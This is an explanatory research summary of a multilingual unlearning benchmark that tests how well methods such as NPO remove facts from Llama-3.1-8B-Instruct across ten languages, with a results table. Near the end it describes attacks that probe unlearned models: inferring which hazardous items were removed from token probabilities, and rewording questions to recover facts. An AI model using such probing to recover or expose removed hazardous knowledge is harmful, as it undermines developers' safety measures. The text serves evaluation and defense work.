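Shao and colleagues' benchmark checks whether a model forgets everything it should without losing other knowledge. It contains 800 matched pairs of facts and 72,000 questions in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. The facts concern events and other developments that postdate Llama 3.1, so the team could teach them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then try to remove half of them.

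In the main experiment, the model should forget a topic in every language but keep the neighboring facts. The team unlearned the topic in one language at a time and tested the model in all ten languages. They also trained a comparison model on only the neighboring facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer for three of the six methods tested.

| Model | Removed topic, same language | Removed topic, other languages | Neighboring topic, same language | Neighboring topic, other languages |
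|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Never taught the removed topic | 7.4 | 7.4 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| NPO | 0.6 | 3.3 | 68.4 | 28.3 |
| SimNPO | 3.1 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 32.4 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting only partly carried over to other languages, because scores were higher in those languages than in the one used for unlearning. But even in the other languages, all six methods scored on average below the model that had never learned the topic, so by that standard the average model had forgotten too much.

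The averages hide some clear failures. With one method, unlearning in English removed the facts almost completely in Bengali, where answers scored 0.01 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap. But unlearning in Bengali left English answers at 0.52, compared with about 0.21 for the model that had never learned the topic. A developer who tests only the language used for unlearning would miss such failures.

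The larger problem was the damage to neighboring topics in other languages. NPO barely changed the model's score on these topics in the language used for unlearning, but in the other languages the score fell from 70.1% to 28.3%. The retain set was also in only one language, so nothing in the training protected neighboring topics in the others. A developer who wants to remove virology but keep immunology would need retain text in every language that matters to its users.

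In a second experiment, the model was supposed to forget a topic in one language and keep it in the others. No developer would want this for hazardous knowledge, and the team describes it as a stress test of control. None of the six methods limited the forgetting to one language. In the other languages, the model answered 75.6% of questions exactly right before unlearning and at most 11.6% afterwards.

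This experiment also shows that a general test can miss damage to neighboring topics. After gradient ascent, the model's score on a multilingual reading test fell only slightly, from 80.9% to 78.7%, but its score on the neighboring topics, in the language used for unlearning, fell from 79.0% to 2.9%.

Excessive forgetting can reveal what a developer removed. The team tested whether someone could tell the removed questions from questions the model had never seen, using the probabilities the model assigned them. They measured this with AUC, where 0.5 means the two groups look alike. The AUC was 0.97 before unlearning and 0.46 for the model that had never learned the topic, but 0.20 after NPO. The removed questions had become unusually improbable, so reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.80. For a hazardous subject, this could help an attacker work out which items on a list the developer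 considered dangerous enough to remove.

Rewording the questions rarely recovered a removed fact in this benchmark. Scores on the removed topics changed by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points, while some scores on neighboring topics fell by as much as 20.7 points. This looks more encouraging than SUITE's results, where indirect and reverse questions recovered many facts, but the new wordings here still asked for the same detail in the same direction. The model had also learned the facts shortly before the team removed them, a condition that made removal easier in Deeb and Roger's tests.
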